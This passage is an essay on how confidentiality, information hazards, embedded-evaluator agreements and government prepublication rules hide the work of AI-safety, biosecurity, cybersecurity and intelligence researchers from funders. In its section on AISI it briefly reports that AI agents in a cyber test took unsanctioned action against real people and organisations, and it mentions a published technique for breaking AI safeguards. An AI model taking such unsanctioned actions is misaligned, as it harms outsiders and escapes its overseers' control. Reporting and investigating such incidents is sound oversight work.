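California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train the most capable models. Their employer may not prevent them from reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with the power to investigate. The largest developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports.

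The law does not give researchers a right to publish, so a researcher who uses the law may do the public a great service and still have nothing to show a grantmaker.

### What stays inside, and why

Nobody outside AI companies knows how much safety research they hold back. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The count leaves out unpublished research, so two companies with the same total could have held back very different amounts.

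Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in July 2025 that many people there worked on safety, mostly on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons. He added that "most of the work which is done isn't published". He and Gao can both be right if OpenAI publishes much of its research on catastrophic risk and little of its everyday work on safeguards. In that case, product engineers have the least published work, and a survey of well-known alignment researchers would miss them.

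*On closed-door AI safety research* says that mundane reasons probably explain most unpublished safety work. A good paper takes time, companies put using a result ahead of writing it up, and a small improvement to a known method may not seem to deserve a paper. A separate reason to withhold some research is that it could help attackers.

Commercial motives are harder to document. A company might keep a technique that makes its models more reliable because customers pay for reliability. It might want a head start if regulation tightens, or prefer not to publish a safety method that it finds too expensive to use. It might also avoid drawing attention to a problem it hasn't solved. The closest evidence comes from the self-driving car industry, where Sandhaus and colleagues (2025) found through interviews that companies withheld crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive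 advantage. The comparison is only suggestive, since AI companies publish a good deal of safety research.

An evaluator who sees only an empty publication list can't tell why the researcher hasn't published, and the possible reasons support different conclusions. Commercial secrecy is mild evidence in a researcher's favor, because a company has little reason to guard worthless results. Lack of time is roughly neutral. A run of small improvements may come from a careful engineer who has not yet had a chance to show originality, or from one who has none.

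### What embedded evaluators may publish

Outside evaluators who work inside AI companies face a version of the same problem. In November 2025, groups that tested Anthropic's models before release could publish independently, but only after the company had reviewed and possibly redacted the text, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's and the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed within days.

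As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the negotiations cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies worried that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and the measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but was not asking to approve whole reports.

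On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic explained there that it cannot share all its safety information publicly, because some of it could help malicious actors and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. It has set up three levels of access, which Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes:

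- Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, investigate a narrow subject and need approval to publish.
- At the middle level they see more and publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public.
- METR, at the top, has similar publishing rights and much more access. Six of its staff have company hardware and office space, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture.

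A separate METR project, which began before these arrangements, shows how redaction works in practice. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and reported its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the missing details were commercially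 sensitive and could help others go faster.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The blogger thezvi, who describes these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that brief pilots without access to the company's internal chat fall well short of what Altman promised. The three researchers whom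 OpenAI fired agree with that criticism.

Evaluators' staff therefore also do work that is partly hidden. A METR analyst may spend weeks interpreting data that readers will never see, and a stranger who later assesses her for a job can read her conclusion but cannot check the reasoning behind it. She is still better off than most company researchers, because METR can publicly describe what is missing and why. An individual engineer would need a letter from her employer to show that her record is incomplete.

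Embedded evaluators work beside company staff and have a reputation outside the company, so they might also become a source of references, though this is speculation. Their agreements concern models and safety practices, and employees would probably be less willing to talk to an evaluator who started assessing them individually.

### Pay in exchange for silence

Company researchers chose their jobs, and perhaps their pay already compensates them for the papers they cannot publish.

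In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared job offers to biologists who were finishing postdoctoral posts, many of whom had more than one offer. Among offers to the same person, those with more freedom to do and publish science came with lower pay. This trade-off did not show up when Stern compared offers across different people, because the most able scientists tend to get offers that are better in every way.

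Henry Sauermann and Michael Roach asked doctoral students in science and engineering how much extra pay they would want to give up publishing in an industry job (*Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists*, 2014). Some would have wanted a lot, and others little.

Both studies predate the AI boom and mostly cover fields where a journal article is the main unit of credit, so they may not apply to AI companies. If they do, many people at secretive companies are there because they care less than others about publishing, which has no obvious connection with ability. But Stern's result is also a reason not to dismiss publication as a sign of ability, because freedom to publish within a company may go to the researchers with the most bargaining power. An evaluator may therefore be right to think a little better of an employee who publishes than of a colleague who does not.

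If a researcher knowingly accepted confidentiality in return for pay and now regrets it, her agreement to the terms is a reasonable answer to a complaint about a low rating. It is a weaker answer for someone who joined DeepMind before 2025 and saw the rules tighten afterwards. In either case, a funder who rejects the better of two applicants because he could not see her work has made a mistake, however well her former employer paid her.

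### The employer's name as a credential

A stronger reply is that company researchers have advantages that help them more than a blog would. Working for a selective employer raises outsiders' estimate of them, as in the noisy-signal model. Their colleagues are trusted in the field, and their salary lets them get by for a few months without a grant. How much the employer's name helps depends on who is assessing them and what that person needs to know.

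Miles Brundage, a well-known team lead, ran OpenAI's policy research and AGI readiness teams. He left in October 2024, partly because, he said, it had become hard to publish there on every subject he cared about. In January 2026 he launched AVERI, an organisation for auditing AI companies, whose founding framework had 47 co-authors, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Confidentiality does not appear to have hurt his credibility much. But he had published widely before and during his time at OpenAI, so his case shows only that a well-known researcher can keep his reputation through some years of restrictions. A lead who had never published would be a fairer test, but outsiders would have trouble finding one.

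A junior engineer whose work on safeguards is all unpublished has a harder time. Suppose she has spent two years building filters that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. If she applies to another AI company, she can take its coding tests, and former colleagues there may vouch for her. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the MATS fellow that breakthroughs "diffuse around informally", so people at nearby companies may already know of her work.

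The employer's name does not distinguish this engineer from her weakest colleague. Her manager can praise her but cannot describe what she built, and praise without detail is close to the kind of academic reference that MATS's interviewees discounted. Confidentiality therefore hurts her little when she applies for a similar job, but much more when she applies for research posts where she needs to show her own ideas.

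The disadvantage is largest for a researcher who leaves a company to seek independent funding. A grantmaker will judge her on a research plan rather than a coding test, which a rival company might have given her. She cannot describe her best results in the application, and her referees, who still work at the company, are also bound by confidentiality. If her plan grows out of her old work, she may have to leave out the strongest argument for it or choose another subject. A funder may also reasonably doubt that she will do as well without the company's computers and colleagues, and being free to discuss her past work would not remove that doubt.

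Unlike a newcomer without money, a researcher who leaves with savings can spend six months on something new, publish it and apply with a public record. For many leavers, being unable to show their old work may therefore only mean a delay. Kokotajlo, who already had readers on LessWrong before he left OpenAI, needed less time than most. A researcher unknown outside her company has to spend those months proving abilities that her former colleagues could confirm in an afternoon. An expert could also assess her quickly by reading her old work in confidence, but it belongs to the company and she cannot share it.

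## Researchers who withhold hazardous work in biosecurity and cybersecurity

A researcher who leaves a company cannot show her old work because the company owns it, but a biosecurity researcher may own her work, be free to publish it, and still withhold it because someone might use it to hurt people. The biosecurity researcher often has no contract or letter to prove that this is why her publication list is short.

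The danger of an information hazard (true information that could do harm if it spreads) depends on who might use it, as Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) explain in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*. A hostile state may be able to use a finding that is worthless to a terrorist without a laboratory. Publishing an obvious idea does little harm if the likely attackers are few and skilled, because they have probably thought of it already, but it may be what they were missing if they are many and unskilled. Most biological findings can help defenders too, so nobody can draw up a list of topics that are always safe or always dangerous.

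Even a warning can be hazardous. *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, by Bakerlee and Alexanian, cites a 1999 email in which Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda had taken up biological weapons only after its enemies repeatedly voiced concern about them. A researcher who takes this seriously may not feel free to name her subject, let alone share her results, whereas an engineer at an AI company can at least say that she works on safeguards.

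### Who decides what is too dangerous

Researchers are usually the first to decide whether to withhold hazardous work. In 2013 a team believed it had found a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could treat, so it chose to publish two papers without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal agreed. Other laboratories later obtained the bacterium, and their results contradicted the team's findings on how new the toxin was and whether existing antitoxins worked. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can make a risk harder to assess. The case also shows that redacted papers can be unreliable credentials, because the team acted responsibly and got two publications, but readers could not check the central claim.

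Bakerlee and Alexanian ask newcomers to consult someone senior before publishing even a blog post on catastrophic biological risks. They point out that if 24 people independently think of a dangerous idea and say nothing, the 25th can still release it irreversibly.

Journals and governments tend to get involved late. In 2005 a US advisory board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, voted unanimously in favor of *Science* publishing a reconstruction of the 1918 flu virus. The journal's editor said he would have published it even if the board had voted the other way. *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research* (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022) describes a case where the board did object. In 2011 two teams had made a deadly bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and the board recommended that their papers leave out key methods. It changed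 its mind in 2012, after the teams revised the papers. The board could only advise, and it later noted that the US government has no authority to order cuts to a publication it does not own or control. Governments can, however, classify research they commission.

Evans and colleagues doubt that scientists should make the final decision on whether to publish hazardous work. Judging a risk may require secret intelligence that scientists cannot see, and their need to publish for their careers works against caution. Lewis and colleagues observe that universities seldom grant tenure for papers a scientist chose not to publish.

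An evaluator can look up a journal's or advisory board's decision about whether to publish hazardous work. But if a researcher decided alone to withhold it, or did so after talking privately with a senior colleague, the evaluator has little evidence beyond the researcher's own account.

### How newcomers learn the rules

The EA Forum post *How can we improve Infohazard Governance in EA Biosecurity?* describes how this caution affects people starting out. Its author, whose research Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding, says she wants more nuance, not less caution. Senior people disagree about what is hazardous, so newcomers cannot learn it by watching them. Senior people also struggle to tell newcomers what they got wrong, because explaining why an idea is dangerous can mean describing the danger in detail.

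Long private conversations would help, but they depend on people who have little time. The author writes that Open Philanthropy's staff acted as gatekeepers for essentially all community-building in effective altruist biosecurity, were unusually cautious even among experts, and were chronically short of time. Newcomers therefore defer to their seniors and concentrate on a few approved ideas. One researcher she quotes was tired of being asked whether they would work on protective equipment or germ-killing ultraviolet light, as if those were the only options.

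Newcomers also have trouble showing their reasoning. The author's example is a stockpile of powered respirators. Respirators for 1% of the world's population, or 80 million people, would cost $40 billion at $500 each and last about five years. To justify the expense, an advocate has to explain why ordinary masks would not be enough in the worst pandemics, which involves threats she is not supposed to describe. A stranger who reads only the publishable part of her argument may conclude that she argues badly.

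A commenter on the post thought this difficulty was smaller than it looks. The commenter argued that fear of natural pandemics or laboratory accidents is enough to justify most policies, and that advocates should always use the least dangerous argument that works. The risk of accidents would probably justify better respirators, for example. If that is right, a junior researcher can often build a public record on the defensive side of her subject. That record will show how well she handles evidence and costs, but not whether she understands the threats that worry her most.

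The head of biosecurity grantmaking at Effective Giving, which advises donors, replied that information hazards were only one of several reasons the field is opaque. The grantmaker wrote that Effective Giving could publish much more if it overcame other obstacles, such as the time it takes to write things up, public relations, and worries about relations with future donors. The grantmaker thought these were easier to fix than information hazards.

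Gregory Lewis, lead author of the 2018 paper, made a similar point in a comment on a forum post by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish about the dangers of both sharing and secrecy. He wrote that information hazards are often, "perhaps usually", not the main reason for discretion, because even safe topics can be politically delicate and a clumsy newcomer can alienate officials whose support an idea needs.

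These replies weaken the case for making allowances. If biosecurity researchers often stay silent because they lack time or want to be tactful, an evaluator who hears "I can't publish, it's hazardous" should not assume that hazard explains the whole gap in someone's record. An applicant who lacked time can do something about it before she applies.

Lewis also wrote that, with three degrees and about five years in medicine and public health, he considered himself about average in credentials and well below average in experience at most expert meetings he attended. He wrote that a good idea in biosecurity succeeds when its author wins over the relevant experts, so he advised newcomers to build knowledge, contacts and credibility. A virologist with a doctorate and ten years at a health agency therefore has plenty to show an evaluator who knows biosecurity, but an AI safety funder who looks for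 posts would find her harder to assess. A talented amateur is worse off, because caution rules out much of the writing that might have made up for not having a degree.

The comments on the governance post also include a case of someone mistaking visibility for seniority. A reader wrote that Alexanian seemed to be a leader in biosecurity, citing her information sessions, podcast appearances and writing. She replied that being considered a senior member of the community was flattering and confusing, since many of her colleagues had worked on biological risk full-time for a decade or more and she had not. Someone else explained the mistake by noting that she was active on the forum and gave talks, while people with decades of experience were less visible to newcomers. This is one anecdote about a newcomer, not a grantmaker, but it comes closer than any other evidence in this field to showing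 legibility bias.

### How far experts disagree

80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* collects the views of 11 biosecurity experts, including government policymakers, grantmakers and researchers. One would disclose information publicly only when absolutely necessary, and thinks that admitting some harm is possible can be the most dangerous disclosure. Another worries much less about technical information than about exciting stories, and thinks it deters attackers to hear honestly how slow, expensive and difficult a biological weapon would be.

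Several of the experts described how secrecy affects reputations. One said that a few people had gained a lot of power in the field through their concern about information hazards. This expert liked most of them, but found that they made too many mistakes on subjects that could be checked to be trusted on those that couldn't. The same expert thought secrecy created unhealthy status hierarchies and was hardest on people one or two levels down. Another remembered struggling even to define the problem when they entered the field, because nobody would state it.

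Secrecy can therefore raise a person's standing as well as lower it. Colleagues give a senior researcher the benefit of the doubt if they believe that person knows alarming things, but when a junior researcher claims to know such things, they see only a lack of publications. All 11 experts were at least mid-career, so the interviews include no first-hand account from a junior researcher.

One expert's rule, "Information should never be shared to make yourself look smarter", conflicts with the use of writing as a credential. AI safety employers encourage applicants to publish partly to see how able they are. A biosecurity researcher who follows the rule can still publish information that is useful to others, but a newcomer usually writes her first posts partly to show her ability.

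### A procedure for deciding

In *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues at the think tank RAND propose replacing private judgement with a set of forms. Their working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, covers research at RAND's own biosecurity centre.

The lead researcher fills in a short form with the project proposal, saying whether the work is likely to produce hazardous information, who might misuse it and who might benefit. This typically takes less than half an hour. Within eight weeks of the start, and before the project's midpoint, she completes a longer form and scores both the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5. The two scores place the project in one of four risk groups. A likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2, for example, put it in the intermediate group. She repeats both forms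 at the end, before publication. The organisation's leaders review her answers and decide, and in hard cases they can ask a board of internal and outside experts for advice.

| Risk group | What Atanda and colleagues recommend | What a stranger could read afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Carry on as normal | The full paper |
| Intermediate | Publish without hazardous parts, such as methods or sensitive datasets | The findings, but not enough to check them |
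| High | Do the research, but share it only with selected people who need to know | Nothing |
| Critical | Do not do the research | Nothing |

Atanda and colleagues admit that the grid is crude. It gives a 0.01% chance of misuse the same likelihood score as a 1% chance. A project's risk group is therefore only a rough measure of its danger, and it does not measure how well the researcher did the work.

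The forms may matter more than the scores to a researcher trying to explain a gap in her record. They provide dated records, and her employer could confirm that it told her to restrict a paper without revealing its contents. In the disclosure model, she would then be among the people who can prove that they had to stay silent. An independent researcher has no leadership to review her forms, so her best substitute is a dated note to a trusted expert, written before she needs a grant.

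### Credit for finding software flaws

Cybersecurity has a much older answer to the same problem, called coordinated disclosure. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and keeps quiet while the maker repairs it. The maker then usually publishes a notice that thanks the finder by name, and the finder can write up the work. Some finders set a deadline after which they will publish even if there is no repair. According to *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency may disclose a flaw as early as 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker. Deadlines exist to make companies act, but they also prevent a slow company from keeping a researcher's best work unpublished.

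Many companies also run bug-bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Google offers more than $31,000 for some. In a public programme, the finder can often publish once the flaw is fixed. Private programmes invite selected researchers, who usually have to agree to say nothing without the company's permission, and a company that fixes a flaw quietly may never give that permission. A researcher could earn a good living from private programmes for years and have no public work to cite in a grant application.

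She would still have some evidence. The platforms that run these programmes commonly award points for valid reports and rank researchers publicly, and an invitation to a private programme is a sign that earlier reports were good. But points do not show whether a researcher made a hundred routine finds or one that took originality, and a funder choosing a research lead would want to know about the original one.

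Another obstacle appeared in 2026, when AI companies began to reserve the full hacking abilities of their strongest models for small groups of approved testers. An approved tester can probably report some results, such as how often a model completes a simulated attack, but the instructions given to the model may help attackers, so they will tend to stay private. Readers without access to the model cannot repeat the test. The company may also want a say over the text, as Anthropic does with evaluators at its lowest level of access.

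Researchers without approval have to work with public models that refuse many cyber requests, so their published results may look weak next to what approved testers report. If companies choose testers partly by reputation, people with a public record get the access that helps them produce more impressive results. No study appears to have checked how companies choose. Even a complete write-up is now weaker evidence of its author's skill than it was a few years ago, because readers may not know whether the author or a model found the flaw.

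### Why biological work may never become safe to show

A software flaw is usually safe to discuss once most users have installed a fix. A weakness in the human immune system can't be patched in the same way, and defences such as vaccines may take years or never arrive. Lewis and colleagues add that biological information can become more dangerous with time, as techniques that once needed a specialist laboratory get cheaper. A biosecurity researcher may therefore have to keep a threat assessment private for her whole career, whereas a cyber researcher can expect to discuss most of her withheld work eventually.

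Bakerlee and Alexanian illustrate the value of waiting with a hypothetical case. Suppose that one weapon design accounts for 5% of all catastrophic biological risk over the next 30 years, and that someone else will make it widely known in 10 years anyway, leaving the world exposed to it for 20 years. If a researcher publishes it today, the exposure lasts 30 years, which is 50% longer, so total risk rises by half of 5%, or 2.5%. She does the world a considerable service by staying silent for those 10 years, but whoever publishes the design in year 10 gets whatever credit there is.

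Some biosecurity work overlaps with cybersecurity. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen out dangerous requests, and researchers look for gaps in it. Millett warns them against announcing a gap that has no fix, setting the company an impossible deadline, withholding a report until someone pays, testing a system without its operator's consent, and making something dangerous to prove the point. Any of these could bring a researcher publicity, money or proof that she was right. A researcher who avoids them can still test a system with the company's consent, but she may have to sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Millett expects few rewards beyond knowing that she has helped. The screening companies have far less money for bounties than large software firms do.

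Researchers who withhold work can still get partial credit in several ways:

- **A redacted paper** counts as a publication and shows how its author writes and frames a problem. Readers cannot check the part she removed, which may be the best part, and the botulinum case shows how this can mislead them.
- **A restricted dataset** lets approved researchers use the work, and they can later say whether it was any good. It helps her only if some of them are willing to speak to an evaluator.
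- **Named authorship without content** is the thinnest kind. An institution can list the title and authors of a report that only a few officials may read, or thank an expert by name for her advice. This confirms that somebody trusted her with the work, but says little about how well she did it.
- **A sealed record** can establish who had an idea first. Security researchers sometimes publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document that reveals nothing practical about its contents. If the document later becomes safe to release, anyone can confirm that it existed on that date. For a biological threat, that day may not come.

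An organisation can also withhold research because it fears speeding up AI development, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did for some years. Staff at such an organisation depend on the same kinds of partial credit.

### The junior who says her ideas are too dangerous to show

Suppose a 24-year-old with a biology degree and no publications applies for a grant to work on pandemic prevention. She writes that she has had several important ideas about possible threats but cannot describe them. She may be telling the truth, but an applicant with no such ideas could write the same thing.

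Some experienced evaluators would mark down an applicant who offers a collection of new ways to cause harm as a qualification. Bakerlee and Alexanian advise newcomers not to brainstorm such ideas, so offering them may show poor judgement. A funder who rewarded such claims would also be paying people to invent hazards. The case is different if the applicant came across a problem during ordinary work, such as testing screening software, and told someone responsible.

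The evaluator should not ask for the ideas by email. Bakerlee and Alexanian tell people with a specific concern to say only that they have one, so that an expert can arrange a safer way to discuss it, such as a phone call. Alexanian's entry on the contact list says she is not a grantmaker in the field, which may reassure people who do not want a funder to hear their first awkward question.

The evaluator can test much of the applicant's ability without learning her secrets. He or she could ask about an old controversy, such as the Australian researchers who were trying to control mice and accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed vaccinated animals. The applicant could discuss whether they should have published in 2001, whom the paper helped, and how much of it others could have predicted. Experts still disagree, so she can't memorise an answer, and the evaluator will quickly see whether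 she can weigh the benefits to defenders against the benefits to attackers. She could also write a short public piece on a defence that works against many diseases. Both tests would take her a few days at most.

If the grant depends on the hidden ideas, an expert has to hear them under a promise of secrecy. The expert can then give the evaluator short answers about whether the ideas are new, whether they would add much to what an attacker could already find, and whether the applicant handled them sensibly. This lets the evaluator judge the work without seeing the hazardous details.

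A favourable report from one expert is weaker evidence than it may seem. Suppose that 1 in 10 applicants who say they are withholding important work actually have some, and that an expert approves 80% of those applicants but also 10% of the rest. Of 100 applicants, the expert approves 8 of the 10 with important work and 9 of the 90 without, so an approved applicant has a 47% chance of having important work. If a second expert with the same accuracy also approves her, and the two make their mistakes independently, the chance rises to 88%. The true figure will be lower in a small field where people learn their views of the threats from one another, because experts will often make the same mistakes. Each extra reader is also one more person who knows the idea.

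An expert who rejects an application may know that the idea is old or would fail, but be unable to explain why without revealing something more dangerous. The applicant then learns only that the expert was unimpressed, and remains as unsure of the rules as she was before.

Unless the hidden ideas are the whole project, the evaluator will probably do best to judge an applicant on the work she can show, and to treat an expert's approval as a tiebreaker between applicants who are about equally good. This will sometimes underrate a brilliant junior researcher, but she can recover more easily than a company engineer can, because she is free to work on a safer problem in the same field and publish the results.

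## Government staff and classified research

A government researcher may need permission to publish even on an unclassified subject, because official rules often cover anything she learned on the job.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) publish much of their research. Intelligence agencies classify most of theirs, so only people whom a government has vetted and given a security clearance may read it. The rules on what staff may publish differ a good deal between these institutions. To compare them, suppose a researcher wants to publish a post on her own blog, written in her own time, arguing that a popular test of AI models gives misleading results.

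### Permission to publish in Britain

AISI belongs to a government department, and its staff work under the Civil Service Management Code. The Cabinet Office's (2016) version forbids civil servants from making public statements that might "draw upon experience gained in their official capacity" without prior approval, and they must clear in advance any text that "draws on official information or experience". The change log on the government's *Civil Service management code* (2013) page lists no later revision of these rules.

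The word "experience" makes the Code broader than a typical company's confidentiality clause. Even if the researcher's post contains no secrets, she needs approval if she learned at AISI why the test misleads people. The Home Office already had a similar rule in 1981, when the Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, told Parliament that his officials needed permission to publish "any book, article or paragraph" touching on government business (Hansard, 1981).

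She would have more trouble if the post also argued that ministers should make companies use a better test. Under the Cabinet Office's *Social media guidance for civil servants* (2014), officials should not comment on government policy without authorisation and should avoid politically controversial issues, both at work and in private. One of its five reminders is "If in doubt, don't post it". These rules affect policy staff more than technical staff, because the purpose of AI governance work is often to make a recommendation to government. The Code also bars officials from taking part, in their official capacity, in surveys or research projects about opinions on policy, even anonymously.

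Public speaking became harder for civil servants in 2025. A private instruction barred mid-ranking and senior officials from events that included question-and-answer sessions or that organisers expected the media to attend (Markson, 2025, *New rules on officials speaking in public will have 'chilling effect'*). The Institute for Government, a think tank, objected. By October the government had clarified that officials could still speak to audiences from the sectors they work with, and that scientific and medical experts could continue public and media engagements (Markson, 2025, *Think tank welcomes 'relaxation' of rules on civil servants speaking in public*). The exception for experts probably covers AISI scientists but may not cover their colleagues in policy.

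The speaking guidance is not public, and a minister told Parliament in February 2026 that there were no plans to publish it, because the policy was still developing (Parallel Parliament, *Civil Servants*, 2026). An official who turned down a conference talk because of the guidance therefore cannot show an evaluator the rule, although the evaluator can look up the Code.

Civil servants normally need their head of department's approval before arranging for a private publisher to issue Crown copyright material, but the Code exempts research papers in learned journals and conference proceedings. Authors still have to clear the content.

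### Money and job titles in the United States

The US ethics rules on outside writing mainly concern pay and job titles. Federal employees may not accept pay from anyone but the government for writing that "relates to the employee's official duties", according to eCFR's *Teaching, speaking, and writing*. A CAISI researcher could therefore post her criticism of the test for free, but she could not charge subscribers for it or accept a grant to write a few posts on the subject. The Long-Term Future Fund once used such grants to help newcomers build a public record.

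Like other government staff, she generally may not use her official title to identify herself when she writes in a personal capacity. The Justice Management Division's *Use of Official Title* lists two exceptions. The title may appear among several other biographical details if it is no more prominent than they are, and it may accompany an article in a scientific or professional journal that carries a suitable disclaimer. So her employer's name helps her less on a blog than in a journal, though a reader could easily look her up.

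These rules do not impose a general ban on unpaid personal posts. But the federal ethics guidance *Teaching, Speaking, & Writing* notes that agencies may add their own requirements for advance review, so an evaluator cannot tell from the ethics rules alone how free a particular official was to write.

### What the two institutes publish

Despite these rules, AISI publishes a great deal. Its blog lists about 40 posts from February to late October 2026. They cover tests of new OpenAI and Anthropic models, a technique for breaking AI safeguards, and an embarrassing incident in which AI agents in one of AISI's own cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later published an investigation of why one of the models had behaved that way.

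Few entries in the list show an author, and those that do tend to be personal pieces by leaders. Research papers do name their authors. AISI presented ten at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference (AISI, 2025). In one, AISI and the research group EleutherAI found that filtering harmful material out of training data could resist later tampering ten times better than safeguards added after training. An AISI author of such a paper has an ordinary public record, and a grantmaker can ask her co-authors outside government about her work without going through the civil service.

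In the United States, the listing for CAISI's research blog shows no bylines, and the centre issued its April 2026 evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in its own name. But CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose publications database lists report authors and prints the names of NIST staff in bold. An August 2026 workshop report on AI and cybersecurity, for example, names four people. A CAISI researcher may therefore get public credit for a technical report but not for a model evaluation that more people read.

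The least visible staff are probably those who advise ministers, negotiate with AI companies or keep the test systems secure. An official's best piece of writing may be a memo that changes a minister's mind, but no funder will see it.

Job titles make up for a little of this. AISI hires some specialists without open competition. The Civil Service Commission (2025), which regulates civil service recruitment, publishes a list of such appointments with names, job titles and pay bands. The list for April to September 2025 includes AISI's head of testing, appointed for 24 months at Pay Band 2, the director grade. The list omits people whose names the department must keep confidential, so staff in the most secret jobs don't have even this credential.

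A government job grade shows how much responsibility someone had, but not whether the ideas were hers or her team's. An evaluator outside government may also not know what a grade such as Pay Band 2 means.

### Lifelong review in the intelligence agencies

US intelligence agencies have much stricter rules than the civil service. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, requires prepublication review for life. Its policy (NSA, 2021) covers current and former staff "in either an official capacity or a private capacity". NSA's *Prepublication Review* lists internet postings, research papers, résumés and letters of recommendation among the things staff must submit. It exempts writing, such as books on gardening, that contains nothing about their intelligence work and nothing they learned through it.

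If a former NSA analyst wrote the post about the misleading AI test using what she learned at the agency, she would have to submit the finished text for review, because the NSA does not accept drafts. The review can take 30 business days (six weeks). A reply to a reader's objection would be another internet posting that needs review, so she could not argue in the comments at anything like normal speed.

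The CIA's rules also make it harder for former officers to get help with a draft. They must get approval before they show a text to a co-author, an editor or a family member, according to the CIA's *Prepublication Classification Review Board*. Researchers elsewhere routinely send drafts to colleagues for criticism. The requirement covers any topic on which an officer had access to classified information, even if she never worked on it. A review takes anywhere from days to months.

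Some people build a public record under these conditions. Timothy Edgar, a former official at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, submitted for review blog posts and opinion articles that appeared in the *Guardian* and the *Wall Street Journal*, according to the court's opinion in *Edgar v. Coats*. He also published a book about surveillance after reviewers made several redactions. The ODNI does not require such private writing to match its official position, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Requires Pre-Publication Review of All Public Information*.

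Edgar nevertheless joined four other former security officials in suing the agencies over prepublication review. He argued that the process had dissuaded him from writing some pieces, according to the First Amendment site of Middle Tennessee State University (MTSU). He made this claim as a litigant, and nobody can count the articles he did not write. An appeals court rejected the challenge in 2021, so the agencies can keep the system.

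### How secret researchers get credit

Prepublication review can limit what a researcher tells outsiders. But colleagues inside a secret organisation can still read her work and reward her for it, sometimes decades before anyone else hears of it.

The best-known case comes from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Codes had always required the sender and receiver to share a secret key in advance. In 1970 the GCHQ engineer James Ellis showed that this was unnecessary in principle. Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician who had recently joined, found a practical method in 1973. The receiver multiplies two large prime numbers and announces the product, which anyone can use to encode a message. Only someone who knows the two primes can decode it, and working them out from the product is extremely hard. In 1974 Malcolm Williamson, also at GCHQ, found a way for two people to agree on a secret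 key over an open line.

Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, along with a method like Williamson's for agreeing on keys. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised a scheme almost identical to Cocks's. All five became famous for this work and eventually won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

GCHQ acknowledged the discoveries only in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died. It then released an internal history that Ellis had written in 1987. The original reports were dated, so historians could credit the three men with being first. Cocks had a successful career at GCHQ, became its chief mathematician and was elected to the Royal Society in 2015. But for 24 years only cleared colleagues could know that he had made one of the most important discoveries in modern cryptography. A university considering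 him for a job in 1985 would have seen hardly any publications.

Cocks's discovery was as impressive as Rivest, Shamir and Adleman's, but theirs did far more for the public because other people could use it. His public record badly understated his ability, but it was a much better guide to how much his work had done for ordinary people's security.

Weapons laboratories have the same division, because only cleared colleagues can judge a warhead design. Managers have to promote designers largely on internal reports and opinions. The military has also long run secret journals such as the *Journal of Defense Research*, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Forum for Classified Research on Cybersecurity*.

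In 2013 the US intelligence agencies created a more formal version for cybersecurity, the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering* (JSCoRE). According to its official NITRD page, researchers doing secret work had lacked a well-known and secure place to publish. Experts review submissions, and readers find the issues on classified networks.

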